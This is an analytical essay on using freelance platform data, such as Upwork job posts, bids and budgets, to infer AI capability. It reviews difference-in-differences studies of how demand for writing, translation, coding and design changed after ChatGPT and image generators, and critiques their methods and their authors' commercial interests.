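# Online labor markets as a leading indicator of AI capability

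## What are online labor markets, and why might they reveal what AI can do?

An online labor market is a website where clients hire freelancers for defined jobs done remotely. Clients use sites such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com to get help with writing, translation, software, design, accounting, customer service and administrative work. Upwork (2026) reported that clients paid for $914 million of work through its site in the third quarter of 2026, a total it calls gross services volume (GSV). Fiverr counted 3.1 million annual active buyers at the end of 2025.

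These sites keep detailed records of what people will pay other people to do. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, economists have used those records to look for signs of what AI can do. If an AI system can write an acceptable product description, some clients will stop paying a person for one, and requests for product descriptions should fall. A fall in requests can therefore be a sign that AI can do the work, but it isn't proof, because clients stop buying things for many reasons. AI is usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers choose those tasks, whereas freelance markets show which tasks clients wanted done enough to pay for.

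### How a job runs, and what goes on record

On Upwork, a job usually starts with a job post, a client's public request for work. Upwork advises clients to state the goal, deliverables, deadline, required skills, budget and what success would look like. Freelancers reply with proposals, in effect bids, and the client can also search profiles and invite freelancers to apply. After some messages or a video interview, the client makes an offer. If the freelancer accepts, a contract begins.

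Upwork says most clients hire within three days of posting a job. Contracts are either fixed-price or hourly. Under a fixed-price contract, the client pays for each milestone in advance into an escrow account, which releases the money once the client approves the work. Under an hourly contract, the freelancer logs time and the site bills the client every week. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) covers 2.26 million Upwork contracts, of which 61% were fixed-price and 39% hourly. When a contract ends, the client can leave a score and written comments, which become part of the freelancer's public history.

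On Fiverr, clients mostly buy services that freelancers have listed, such as logo design, instead of posting jobs. Each listing, which the site calls a Gig, usually offers Basic, Standard and Premium packages at set prices. According to Fiverr, the client picks a package, adds any extras, pays, and then accepts the delivery or asks for revisions.

The two models overlap. Fiverr clients can also post a brief and collect offers, and Upwork sells ready-made packages through its Project Catalog. A client who switches from posting jobs to buying packages is no longer counted in job posts, even if they spend just as much.

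| Record | How it arises | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job posts | A client publishes a request | Demand for a type of work | Some posts lead to no hire; some purchases need no post |
| Bids per post | Freelancers send proposals | Competition for each job | Rises when clients post less, but also when proposals get easier to write |
| Budgets | The client states a sum in the post | What the client expects to pay | The final payment may differ |
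| Posted rates | Freelancers set a price on a profile or Gig | Asking prices | Freelancers who win no work still post a rate |
| Contracts | A client hires someone | Actual hires | A tiny job and a huge one each count once |
| Earnings | The client pays | Price times quantity of work | The average moves when the mix of jobs changes |

Few outsiders see every row of that table. Siddiq and Zhang had contracts, profiles and posted rates, but no job posts or proposals, and they had the posted rates only as of March 2026. They also could not see freelancers who had closed their accounts before then. This is a weakness in a study of falling demand, because the freelancers who gave up may be the ones who lost the most.

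The records are also changing. In August 2026 Upwork opened a connection that lets AI agents draft job posts and search for freelancers directly. If clients can now post a job with almost no effort, more posts will probably end without a hire, and a post from late 2026 is not quite comparable to one from 2021.

### The case for watching freelancers first

*AI's first substitution*, a February 2026 article by Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate card and bill payment company Ramp, makes the case most plainly. Kharazian argues that nurses, chefs, construction workers and the like dilute any effect of AI on the whole workforce, so it could take years to show up in the totals. Economists therefore look at the people a change is likely to reach first. Freelancers are one such group, because a company can let their contracts expire and stop posting new ones, whereas dismissing an employee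 can mean severance pay and a human resources process.

Kharazian's other argument is that freelancers sell individual tasks rather than filling a role, as employees do. They write one blog post, design one logo or fix one piece of code, and they need little inside knowledge of the client's business to do it. This is the better of the two arguments for anyone interested in capability. A staff copywriter drafts text but also attends meetings, gets approvals and learns what the boss dislikes, so AI could take over the drafting without eliminating the job. An order for a single product description involves only the writing, so a fall in such orders has fewer possible explanations.

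Siddiq and Zhang add that Upwork clients choose among many plausibly interchangeable freelancers on short contracts, so a change in what clients value should show up fairly soon in whom they hire. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, the Ramp study behind Kharazian's article, Stevens (2026) calls these marketplaces "a natural choice" for studying AI's early effects and finds that client companies are moving money from them to AI providers.

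Clients can drop freelancers at no cost when AI improves, but they can also do so when sales slow or a project ends, so demand for freelancers responds quickly to many things besides AI. Online labor markets also overrepresent short, well-specified, remote tasks, which are the things language models do best. A collapse in orders for blog posts would be evidence that AI can write blog posts, but much weaker evidence that it can run a warehouse.

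In 2025 Upwork told Axios (*AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study*) that its data offer early indicators of which skills will be in demand. This claim is about what employers will want rather than what AI can do. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* makes a broader claim, that the same data contain "many indicators of what's at play in the broader labor market".

Upwork has a commercial interest in these findings. It charges clients a fee of 3% to 10% on what they pay freelancers, so it gains when companies believe that changes in work appear first in freelance hiring. It also gains when investors believe that AI is not taking away its business, and the same 2025 research described AI substitution as "real, but limited and transitional". In July 2026, Upwork (2026) announced that the share of skilled US knowledge workers who freelance had risen from 28% to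 38% in one year, based on a survey of 2,400 people. The size of that increase and Upwork's interest in the result are both reasons for some caution.

Upwork's statements deserve more weight when they run against its own interest. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reported in August 2026 that AI was automating low-complexity jobs on the site faster than Upwork had expected. Ramp also has an interest, since Kharazian's article recommends Ramp's own data for tracking the question. OpenAI, which sells AI, produced the November 2026 study *Work at the Frontier* with a company that sells access to freelancers, and the study's headline findings include larger budgets for AI-related projects. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but they are a reason to prefer data that outsiders can collect and check.

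### Leading what?

A leading indicator is an economic series that tends to change direction before the thing one wants to predict. A coincident indicator changes at about the same time, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Building permits, for example, lead housebuilding because builders need a permit before they can start. An indicator leads only relative to a particular outcome, but people who call freelance markets a leading indicator often don't say which outcome they mean. It could be AI capability, AI adoption or overall employment, and whether freelance markets lead depends on which one it is.

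An AI system has a capability if it can complete a given task to a stated standard, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A client cannot replace an illustrator with a system that does not yet work, so freelance demand should fall only after the capability exists, which strictly makes it a lagging indicator. Clients might hire less before then because they expect better AI soon or overrate the AI they have, but neither would be evidence that AI can do the work. A more plausible claim, though more modest than the usual one, is that the market could reveal a capability before the public otherwise learns of it. If no benchmark covers product photography, a drop in orders for product photographs might be the first visible sign that AI can produce them.

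Adoption means actual use of AI for a task, and it depends on cost, awareness and trust as well as capability. Freelance clients may well adopt AI sooner than the rest of the economy because they have few existing arrangements to undo. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) released more direct data on adoption, covering ChatGPT use for 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries. These data show what people use ChatGPT for, but not whether the results were good or whether the users would otherwise have paid someone.

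Freelance spending is least reliable as an indicator of total employment. Kharazian warns that substitution at individual firms does not imply job losses across the economy, and Stevens gives the same caveat about the spending results. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked AI spending to workforce records for 21,559 US firms and found that the heaviest adopters increased employment by roughly 10% after adopting. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because firms that are growing anyway may buy more AI. But it does not support treating falling freelance spending as a forecast of layoffs.

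Because adoption doesn't always match capability, demand for freelancers can make AI look either less or more capable than it is. Suppose AI translates contracts as well as a professional does. A client may still hire the professional because a court or an insurer wants a named person to answer for the text. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives accountability as one reason an occupation can survive AI that does many of its tasks, along with customers who want to deal with a human and lower costs that bring in more business. Demand can also fall before AI matches professionals, for example when a client with $30 to spend accepts AI copy that is clearly worse than a freelancer's because it is nearly free.

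### Exposure scores

To find an effect of AI in platform data, researchers must decide which kinds of work they expect AI to affect. Most use an AI exposure score, which rates how far AI could do or speed up the tasks in a job category. A common choice is the set of scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. Siddiq and Zhang use its "E1" version, which is the share of an occupation's tasks for which a large language model alone (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) could at least halve the time needed at equal quality. Scores range from 0 to 1. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80, and the average freelancer in their sample works in a category that scores about 0.25. Upwork's categories differ from the occupations that Eloundou and colleagues scored, so Siddiq and Zhang used a language model to match them by meaning, which adds some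 error.

A score of 0.80 means that a language model could halve the time four-fifths of the tasks take, not that AI can do four-fifths of the job unaided. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of the field, object that exposure measures assess only whether automation is feasible and ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely it is and how fast it happens.

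The scores also become outdated because, as Kharazian points out, what counts as "AI-exposed" changes with each more capable model. And E1 covers only language models, so Siddiq and Zhang give audio and music production as an example of an unexposed category even though AI music generators exist. If musicians on Upwork are losing work to those generators, they make a poor comparison group, and the estimated effect of AI is too small.

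### Difference-in-differences, with an example

A raw fall in demand combines the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that happened in the same months. The standard way to separate them is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period.

Say that clients published 1,000 job posts a month in exposed categories before ChatGPT and 700 a year later. That is a fall of 30%. Over the same year, posts in unexposed categories went from 1,000 to 850, a fall of 15% that AI presumably did not cause. Had the exposed categories shrunk at the same rate, they would have ended the year with 850 posts. They had 700. The shortfall of 150 posts, measured against the expected 850, is the relative fall:

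1 − 0.70/0.85 ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

So the estimated effect is 18%, not 30%. Subtracting one percentage from the other gives 15 percentage points, which is a different quantity, so it helps to check which of the two a study reports. Even if AI caused the entire effect, the 18% measures a change in clients' purchases, not the share of jobs that AI can now do.

Published studies run the same comparison as a regression, usually on logarithms. In the example, the coefficient would be ln 0.70 − ln 0.85, or about −0.194, which converts back to the same 18%. Siddiq and Zhang let exposure vary continuously instead of splitting freelancers into two groups, and estimate how much further demand fell as exposure rose. Stevens applies the method to companies, and counts a company as more exposed if it spent a larger share of its money on freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT.

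The estimated effect depends on the 850 figure, which nobody observed. It comes from the assumption of parallel trends, that both groups would have changed at the same rate without AI. Researchers test this assumption by checking whether the groups changed at similar rates beforehand, and Siddiq and Zhang had seven quarters before ChatGPT's release to check. A good match in those quarters supports the assumption but cannot rule out a shock that arrived at about the same time as ChatGPT and hit writers harder than photographers. If a slump in marketing budgets alone would have reduced the exposed categories to 800 posts, the effect of AI shrinks to 12.5%, and if it would have reduced them to 750, the effect is under 7%.

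## When does a fall in demand mean that AI can do the task?

Suppose a study correctly estimates that AI reduced demand for freelance product descriptions by 18%. It still isn't obvious what we can infer about AI from that figure. After a model becomes able to write product descriptions, clients have to learn that it can, and using it has to cost less than hiring someone, including the time it takes to check the result. Job posts fall only once clients then switch to the model.

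If any of these links is missing, demand for freelancers can hold steady even when AI can do the task, so steady demand is poor evidence that AI can't do it. A fall in demand is more informative, but how much more depends on how clients decide whether to hire.

### The client's decision

Take a client who would pay a freelancer a price *w*. Trying AI first costs *a* for the AI and *r* for the time spent checking its work. The work is acceptable with probability *p*. If it isn't, the client hires the freelancer after all and pays *w* on top. The expected cost of trying AI is

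a + r + (1 − p)w.

Trying AI pays when this is less than *w*, which simplifies to

p > (a + r)/w.

For example, if w = $80, a = $1 and r = $15, the threshold is 16/80, or 20%. A sensible client would try an AI that fails almost four times in five, because a failed attempt wastes $16 and a success saves $64.

Now suppose that each failure also costs the client *L*, perhaps because a faulty translation goes out before anyone notices. The threshold becomes

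p > (a + r + L)/(w + L).

With L = $400, the threshold is 416/480, or about 87%. The AI, its price and the freelancer's price are unchanged, but the AI now has to succeed more than four times as often before the client will try it. If checks caught nine in ten failures before they did harm, the average loss per failure would fall to $40 and the threshold to about 47%.

The price of the AI hardly matters here. If it were free, the thresholds would still be about 19% and 86%. The cost of checking matters much more. In the case without *L*, doubling *r* to $30 raises the threshold from 20% to 39%. So a tool that made AI's work easier to check could reduce demand for freelancers even if the work got no better.

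*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied the version without *L* to OpenAI's benchmark of the same name, which is built from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. On the 220 tasks analyzed, a professional's work cost $361 on average and reviewing an AI's attempt cost $86, while running the AI cost less than a dollar. The break-even success rate was therefore about 24%. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's 12.5% of the time, so trying it first would have raised costs by about 11%. They preferred o4-mini's work 29.1% of the time, enough to save about 6%. A client who started trying AI first with o4-mini, but not with GPT-4o, would have been responding to a real improvement, even though o4-mini still lost most of the comparisons.

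These models date from 2024 and 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, runs newer models on an adapted version of the tasks, but it reports Elo ratings, which are relative and can't be used in place of *p*.

The value of *p* also depends on what the client will accept. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's, only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". GPT-5's win rate was 39%, but its success rate would be roughly 80% for a client who accepts anything usable. About 3% of the failures were catastrophic, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of such mistakes, which is the *L* that made the difference between 20% and 87% above.

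### How would a client know?

The rule assumes that clients know *p*, and most of them can't. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how reliable a model must be before checking its drafts stops being worthwhile. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find and ten to fix, while missing one means losing ten hours. Checking is worthwhile unless fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that a model is that good, a client would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error, and few clients order that many.

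Most clients must therefore judge AI by a few attempts and by what they hear, and they can overestimate or underestimate it. Lijo discusses an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants used AI on a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities. They finished faster than consultants without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, although Lijo notes that people might also check little because an experiment has low stakes. Clients who behaved this way would stop posting jobs that AI does badly, and platform data would show the same fall in demand as if AI did them well.

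### What the size of a fall can tell us

If a share *s* of clients try AI first and hire a freelancer only when it fails, job posts fall by *s* × *p*, where *p* is the AI's success rate. A 20% fall could mean that every client tries an AI that succeeds one time in five, or that a quarter of clients try one that succeeds four times in five. Data on job posts alone is not enough to tell which is happening.

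Since *s* can't exceed 1, if AI alone caused a 20% fall in demand, it did at least 20% of the jobs to a standard the clients accepted. The main difficulty is establishing that AI alone caused the fall.

AI progress below the threshold does not affect demand. The client with the $80 job behaves the same way whether AI succeeds 5% or 19% of the time, and starts trying it only when the success rate is just over 20%. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a theoretical model of whole jobs, where firms automate in discrete steps, sometimes several tasks at once, even when AI improves smoothly.

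Clients have different thresholds, so total demand can still decline gradually. But the order in which types of work decline depends on how easily clients can check the work, as well as on how good AI is at it. A client can judge a logo at a glance, but one who reads no Japanese has to pay someone who does to check a Japanese translation. Demand for logos could therefore fall before demand for Japanese translation even if AI were no better at logos.

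### Why better AI can also raise demand

This section has so far considered only cases where AI replaces freelancers. AI can also make freelancers more productive, and the effect on demand for them then depends on how many more people buy their services when the price drops.

Suppose ten clients each pay a designer $80 for a logo that takes two hours. With AI, the designer needs one hour and charges $40. If fifteen clients then want a logo, job posts rise by 50%, while hours worked and money spent both fall by 25%. If thirty clients want one, posts, hours and spending all rise, even though the improvement in AI is the same.

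AI also creates new kinds of work, such as connecting a company's software to a language model. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore argue that the effect on jobs depends on how much work the technology takes over, how strongly customers respond to lower prices, and what new tasks appear.

Freelancers often find that AI both raises their productivity and replaces human work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Of these, 21 used generative AI, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people, and 13 were in both groups. One graphic designer said that a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI at most 15 minutes, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result.

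In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) checked whether, across Upwork as a whole, work that is relatively common on ChatGPT had become a smaller part of the platform. For each of 63 types of work, they measured how common it was by dividing its share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. The authors work at OpenAI and Upwork, so the commercial interests described earlier apply.

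Of the 63 types of work, 43 fitted simple replacement, meaning that they were either relatively common on ChatGPT and lost share on Upwork, or relatively uncommon on ChatGPT and gained share. The other 20 showed the opposite pattern. If ChatGPT use and Upwork demand were unrelated, about half the types would fit by chance, so the two seem to be connected, but only loosely. Because these figures are shares of the total, a type of work can also lose share while its posts increase, as long as other types grow faster.

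The same report also has possible signs that AI increases demand. On hourly contracts, freelancers on AI-related jobs worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days than freelancers on other jobs of the same type posted in the same month. Chin and colleagues compare this to the rebound effect in energy economics, where people use more of something once it becomes cheaper. I think the difference in hours is weak evidence that AI caused the extra work, because clients with bigger projects may be the ones who ask for AI.

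### A model in which demand rises, then falls

AI can also make workers in a line of work more productive at first and replace them later. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) showed that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for people in the remaining steps, while automating every step lowers demand for them. *AI and Freelancers* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2024) used a similar idea in a model of freelance markets and compared the model with platform data. The final version appeared in a journal as *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026).

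Their model has *n* identical freelancers, each deciding how many jobs to take on, with the price falling as the total number of jobs rises. Economists call this Cournot competition. Let *x* be the share of a job's tasks that AI can complete. A job that costs a freelancer *c* to do without AI costs (1 − x)c with it. Clients pay a price of S(x) − bQ, where *Q* is the total number of jobs and *b* sets how quickly the price drops as *Q* grows. S(x) stands for the size of the market. It shrinks as AI improves, because more clients do the work with AI themselves, and it shrinks faster the better AI gets. Each freelancer then takes on

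q = [S(x) − (1 − x)c] / [(n + 1)b]

jobs. A small improvement in AI changes the top of that fraction in proportion to S′(x) + c. Here *c* is the saving in the freelancer's costs, and S′(x), which is negative, is the loss of demand. While the saving is larger, freelancers get more jobs and more profit. Once the loss is larger, every further improvement hurts them. Qiao and colleagues call the value of *x* where the two cancel out the inflection point.

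In an invented example with nine freelancers, b = 1, c = 40 and S(x) = 100 − 50x², each freelancer does 6 jobs when AI can do none of the tasks, 6.8 when it can do 40% of them, 6 again at 80%, and 5 at 100%. Someone who compared demand at 0% with demand at 80% would see no change, even though AI was now doing most of the work.

Qiao and colleagues assume that the loss of demand is smaller than the cost saving when AI can do nothing and larger when it can do everything. The two therefore have to cross somewhere in the model, but this doesn't establish that real markets have an inflection point. S(x) also combines capability with adoption. They expect demand to shrink faster and faster partly because clients hear about AI from one another and share know-how, which could happen in a real market even if AI didn't improve.

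### Translators lost work and web developers gained it

Qiao and colleagues collected the work histories of 7,582 translators, 15,000 web developers and 6,743 construction designers on a large freelance platform. They chose construction design as the unaffected group because ChatGPT could do little of it. They kept freelancers who had accepted a job before November 2022, matched each translator or developer to a similar construction designer, and compared their work from May to October 2022 with their work from January to October 2023. The groups had followed similar trends in the months before ChatGPT's release.

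They also repeated the analysis with a different method, which keeps more freelancers and weights them to make the groups comparable. The directions stayed the same, but the effects shrank by about half or more:

| Market | Jobs, matched | Earnings, matched | Jobs, weighted | Earnings, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and localization | −9.0% | −29.7% | −4.0% | −11.6% |
| Web development | +6.4% | +66.5% | +3.6% | +32.7% |

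The earnings figures are especially hard to interpret, and the 66.5% does not measure a typical developer's pay rise. Freelancers had no job in their main field in about four-fifths of the months in the data, and zero has no logarithm. The usual remedy is to add one to earnings before taking logs, but the resulting percentage then depends heavily on how many people go from no work to some work, and even on whether earnings are in dollars or cents.

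Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that ChatGPT could do most of a translation job but only parts of a web development job, such as checking code. Two other results fit this explanation. Web developers in the United States, who probably had easier access to ChatGPT, gained more than those elsewhere, whereas location made no significant difference to translators. Experienced translators lost more than inexperienced ones, perhaps because ChatGPT made their experience less valuable, though they may also have expected demand to fall and left.

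### Does this support the model or only fit it?

The model mostly fits the results. In *AI and Jobs* (2023), an article for general readers, Rui wrote that the team had used the model to hypothesize that ChatGPT would hurt translators and help web developers. The conference paper reverses this order, presenting the two effects as discoveries and the model as their explanation. If the model came after the results, the fact that it matches them is much weaker evidence for it.

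The results for other markets raise a bigger problem. Of the 11 markets in the conference paper, nine gained relative to construction design, and only translation and business writing lost. The largest gain was in photography, where freelancers got about 36% more jobs. Photography scores just 0.02 on the exposure scale that Siddiq and Zhang use. If AI can do almost none of a photographer's work, *x* barely changes, and the model implies almost no change in demand.

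A more likely explanation is that something else was helping photographers or hurting construction designers. A slump in building, for instance, would make every other market look better than it was. Measured against photographers, web developers would have lost roughly a fifth of their jobs. This calculation is rough because the matched samples differ, but it is enough to make the reported gain for web developers doubtful. The loss for translators is more certain, because a shrinking comparison group would have hidden part of it. Other studies also disagree about programming. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports, for example, that a study by Demirci and colleagues found a 21% fall in posts for automatable writing and coding jobs.

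Qiao and colleagues offer a sharper test, based on the prediction that once a market has passed its inflection point, better AI should never help its freelancers again. They estimated separate effects for ChatGPT's original release and the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. No market lost from the first release and gained from the second. But only translation and business writing had lost from the first, so only those two could have contradicted the prediction. Both declined further after March 2023, though this would also have happened if clients were still discovering the original ChatGPT.

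More recent data are inconclusive. Chin and colleagues report that web development's share of Upwork posts fell by 1.98 percentage points between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, the largest drop of any type of work, while mobile development's share rose by 2.27 points. The drop could mean that web development has passed its inflection point, but it is hard to see why AI would replace people who build websites while increasing demand for people who build apps. A convincing test would require first measuring how much of each job AI can do, then using this to predict which markets will pass their inflection points, and later checking whether they did.

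### After the work has left the platform

Even where a fall in demand reflects AI capability, it can do so only while some demand remains. Suppose that posts for blog articles drop from 1,000 a month to 50. If AI then became twice as good at writing them, posts could fall by at most another 50 a month. Chance alone would move a count of 50 by about 7, or 14%, from month to month, so a real decline would be hard to see.

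Writing is now so small a share of Upwork posts that the site is of little use for judging whether this year's models write better than last year's. Chin and colleagues found that content writing made up 14.5% of sampled ChatGPT conversations but only about 1.3% of Upwork posts in the first half of 2026. For professional and business writing, the figures were 10.2% and 0.4%. The gap doesn't measure lost jobs, because people would never have paid for much of what they write with ChatGPT.

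The remaining posts also come disproportionately from clients for whom AI fails or a mistake would be expensive. They therefore no longer represent the original task, and their average price can rise even if the price of each job stays the same.

Progress after this point can still be valuable. In Lijo's model, when mistakes are serious enough, cutting a model's error rate from 1% to 0.1% saves as much checking time as cutting it from 10% to 1%. But the people who save that time already use AI, so they have no reason to post a job for the task itself. Some of them may pay freelancers to correct what AI produces, which Chin and colleagues count as AI-related work. Demand for corrections could reflect progress that no longer affects demand for writing. But it would rise as people used AI more and fall as AI's output improved, so the direction of a change would again be ambiguous.

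## How did demand for freelance work change after ChatGPT and image generators?

Three research teams counted job posts on large freelance sites before and after ChatGPT's release. All three found that posts for work ChatGPT seemed able to do fell 20% to 24% relative to other work. The teams disagree about programming, and about whether image generators had any effect.

Job posts reflect demand more directly than freelancers' work histories do, but many lead to no hire. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, note that as few as 25% of posts on the site they studied ended with the client choosing a freelancer.

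### Writing and coding

Demirci and her coauthors studied posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a leading global site that they do not name. Clients tag each post with the skills it requires, and the team used an algorithm to group tags that often appear together. The main sample contains 1.22 million fixed-price posts from about 542,000 clients in 61 countries.

The team expected ChatGPT to affect three groups of jobs: writing; software, app and web development; and engineering (mostly electrical engineering and technical programming). They compared these with data entry, audio services and video services, which they call manual-intensive. They left out translation because tools such as Google Translate had already changed it. They also left out social media marketing, search engine optimization and statistical analysis, because demand for these had not moved in parallel with demand for the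 comparison group before ChatGPT.

In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the three exposed groups fell by 21% relative to the comparison group. Posts for writing jobs fell by 30%, software by 21% and engineering by 10%, though the engineering decline is not statistically significant on its own.

Based on the standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the overall fall is roughly 7% to 33%. Three other statistical methods gave falls of 16% to 21%. The team got similar results with hourly jobs and with a different comparison group, and found no effect when they tested a false release date for ChatGPT.

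The true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests, because the usual standard errors tend to be too small with only three groups of jobs on each side. An unrelated change in one group can also shift the whole comparison. Video services rose from 2.9% to 3.9% of all posts after ChatGPT's release, and whatever caused that growth made the exposed groups look worse by comparison. In total posts, and relative to data entry alone, writing fell by 22% but software by only about 5%. The estimated fall in software therefore depends much more on the comparison group than the fall in writing does.

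Demirci and colleagues also looked at how often people searched Google for phrases such as "ChatGPT writing". A rise of one standard deviation in these searches was associated with 8% fewer posts. This makes it more likely that ChatGPT caused the fall, since a general slump in freelance hiring would not be expected to track searches about ChatGPT. The searches are less useful for judging capability because they measure awareness. People probably search most for the uses they have heard work well, so awareness and capability are hard to separate.

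### Images

DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which make pictures from written descriptions, opened to the public between July and September 2022. The same study found that posts for graphic design and 3D modeling fell by 17% relative to manual-intensive work over the following year. ChatGPT came out during that year, so the team also looked only at the months before its release and found a 13% fall.

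This result is much weaker than the one for writing. Posts for 3D modeling fell by 16%, almost as much as the 18% for graphic design, which is odd because the image generators of 2022 made flat pictures. Under one of the alternative methods, the fall in 3D modeling was only 3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The effect also nearly disappears if we simply add up the posts. Before the image generators, the site had 2.27 posts for graphic design and 3D modeling for every manual-intensive post. Afterwards it had 2.24, a relative fall of about 1%. The published 17% is so much larger because the regression gives every country and every group of jobs the same weight, so a drop in a country with a handful of posts a week counts as much as an equal percentage drop in a country with thousands. The weights matter far less for ChatGPT, where adding up the posts in the same way gives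 a fall of 17% instead of 21%.

### Competition and the jobs that remained

To see how the remaining jobs had changed, the team looked at clients who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release. Relative to manual-intensive work, posts in the exposed groups attracted 8.6% more bids, had 5.7% higher maximum budgets and listed 0.5% more skill tags.

In their 2025 *Management Science* paper, Demirci and colleagues described the remaining jobs as more complex and better paid. "More complex" overstates the change, because a 0.5% increase in tags amounts to one extra tag in every 40 posts if each post has five.

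The higher budgets are a larger change, but they don't show that clients would pay more for the same job. Clients may have stopped posting the cheapest jobs, which would change the mix of jobs rather than their prices (a composition effect). Following the same clients over time doesn't rule this out, because a client can give small jobs to ChatGPT and keep posting large ones.

### Which kinds of writing and translation fell?

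"Writing" covers everything from product blurbs to novels, and a language model may be good at one and bad at another. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, used much finer categories. They took more than 3 million posts from another unnamed site, dating from January 2021 to September 2023, and sorted them by skill tags into 116 clusters. They then labeled each cluster according to what language models could do in November 2022:

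- In 12 *substitutable* clusters, a non-expert with a language model could produce work of similar quality without an expert.
- In 59 *complementary* clusters, the work still needed an expert, but a language model could at least halve the expert's time.
- In 45 *unaffected* clusters, a language model would save less time than that.

The team did the labeling in 2024 with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and overrode its suggestions where they disagreed. By then they knew roughly what had happened to freelance writers and translators, so hindsight may have influenced some labels even though they tried to consider only what was possible in 2022.

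Posts in substitutable clusters fell by 24% relative to unaffected ones, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 37%. Much of this gap arose because posts in unaffected clusters rose by 17%. Teutloff and her coauthors subtract 17 from 24 to put the outright fall in substitutable posts at 7%. The two changes should instead be multiplied, which gives 0.76 × 1.17 ≈ 0.89, a fall of about 11%. Posts in complementary clusters fell by about 5% relative to unaffected ones, which could easily be due to chance.

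The estimated fall was largest for short jobs. Relative to unaffected work, substitutable posts fell by 25% for jobs of up to three weeks, 13% for three to nine weeks, 11% for nine to 18 weeks and 6% for anything longer. Only the first figure is statistically significant, and the estimates are too imprecise to show that posts for the shortest jobs fell more than posts for jobs of three to nine weeks. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if ChatGPT mostly replaced small, self-contained pieces of writing.

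The differences between individual clusters are the most interesting part:

| Cluster | Change in posts relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| "About us" pages | −59% |
| Real estate writing | −52% |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% |
| Blog content | −20% |
| Machine learning | +29% |
| AI-powered chatbots | +179% |

If AI alone caused the falls in this table, it did at least 59% of the "about us" jobs acceptably. That is a much stronger claim about AI than the 30% for writing as a whole, and a more useful one, because someone could test it by asking a model to write some "about us" pages.

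Posts for translation jobs fell more for Western European languages, which language models handled better at the time, than for Arabic and Hebrew. A difference in AI's ability is a more natural explanation here than in a comparison of writing with video editing, because the translation jobs are otherwise alike and many clients can't check the result, whichever the language. However, posts for Spanish translation and localization did not fall significantly, even though Spanish is one of the languages that models handle best. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that this work requires a feel for nuance, but most translation into other languages requires it too.

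One exception may also be due to chance. The team estimated effects for about 70 clusters, so some will look significant by luck, and some clusters may have been on different trends before ChatGPT. They therefore advise readers to focus on the largest rises and falls.

Posts for AI-powered chatbots almost tripled because businesses wanted chatbots. That increase is a sign of adoption, but it doesn't show that the chatbots worked well or that AI could build them. Most complementary work had no similar increase. Posts for novices in complementary clusters fell by 15% relative to unaffected work, perhaps because clients' own staff could now do the simpler jobs with ChatGPT.

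The main result held up under several checks. The team found no effect when it tested a false ChatGPT release date of May 2022. When it shuffled the three labels among clusters at random, few shuffles produced a fall as large as the real one. Removing graphic design from the unaffected group, in case image generators had reduced demand for it, made almost no difference.

Posts in substitutable clusters on this site also drew about 22% more applicants each, because the total number of applicants hardly changed while the number of jobs fell. The best estimate is that clients' average budgets fell by about 12%, but the change was not statistically significant. Taken with the 5.7% rise in the other study, this leaves little basis for saying that the remaining jobs paid more.

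### Clients left faster than freelancers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, measured both demand and supply. The latest version of their study covers 1.6 million jobs from September 2021 to August 2023, along with the bids and completed transactions. They grouped jobs with similar skill tags into 1,082 submarkets. Of these, they counted 917 as exposed because the skills matched occupations with above-median exposure to language models, and used the other 165 for comparison.

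The team read its regression coefficients directly as percentages, which overstates large falls. Using the same conversion as the other two studies, posts in exposed submarkets fell by 20% and bids by 15%, so demand fell further than supply. The total value of completed transactions there fell by 27%.

Bids per post rose by about 15%, according to the regression. This is hard to reconcile with a 20% fall in posts and a 15% fall in bids, which would imply a rise of only 5%. The likely cause is that this team also added one to every number before taking logarithms, which matters most in submarkets with few posts. The regression is therefore better evidence that bids per post rose than of how much they rose.

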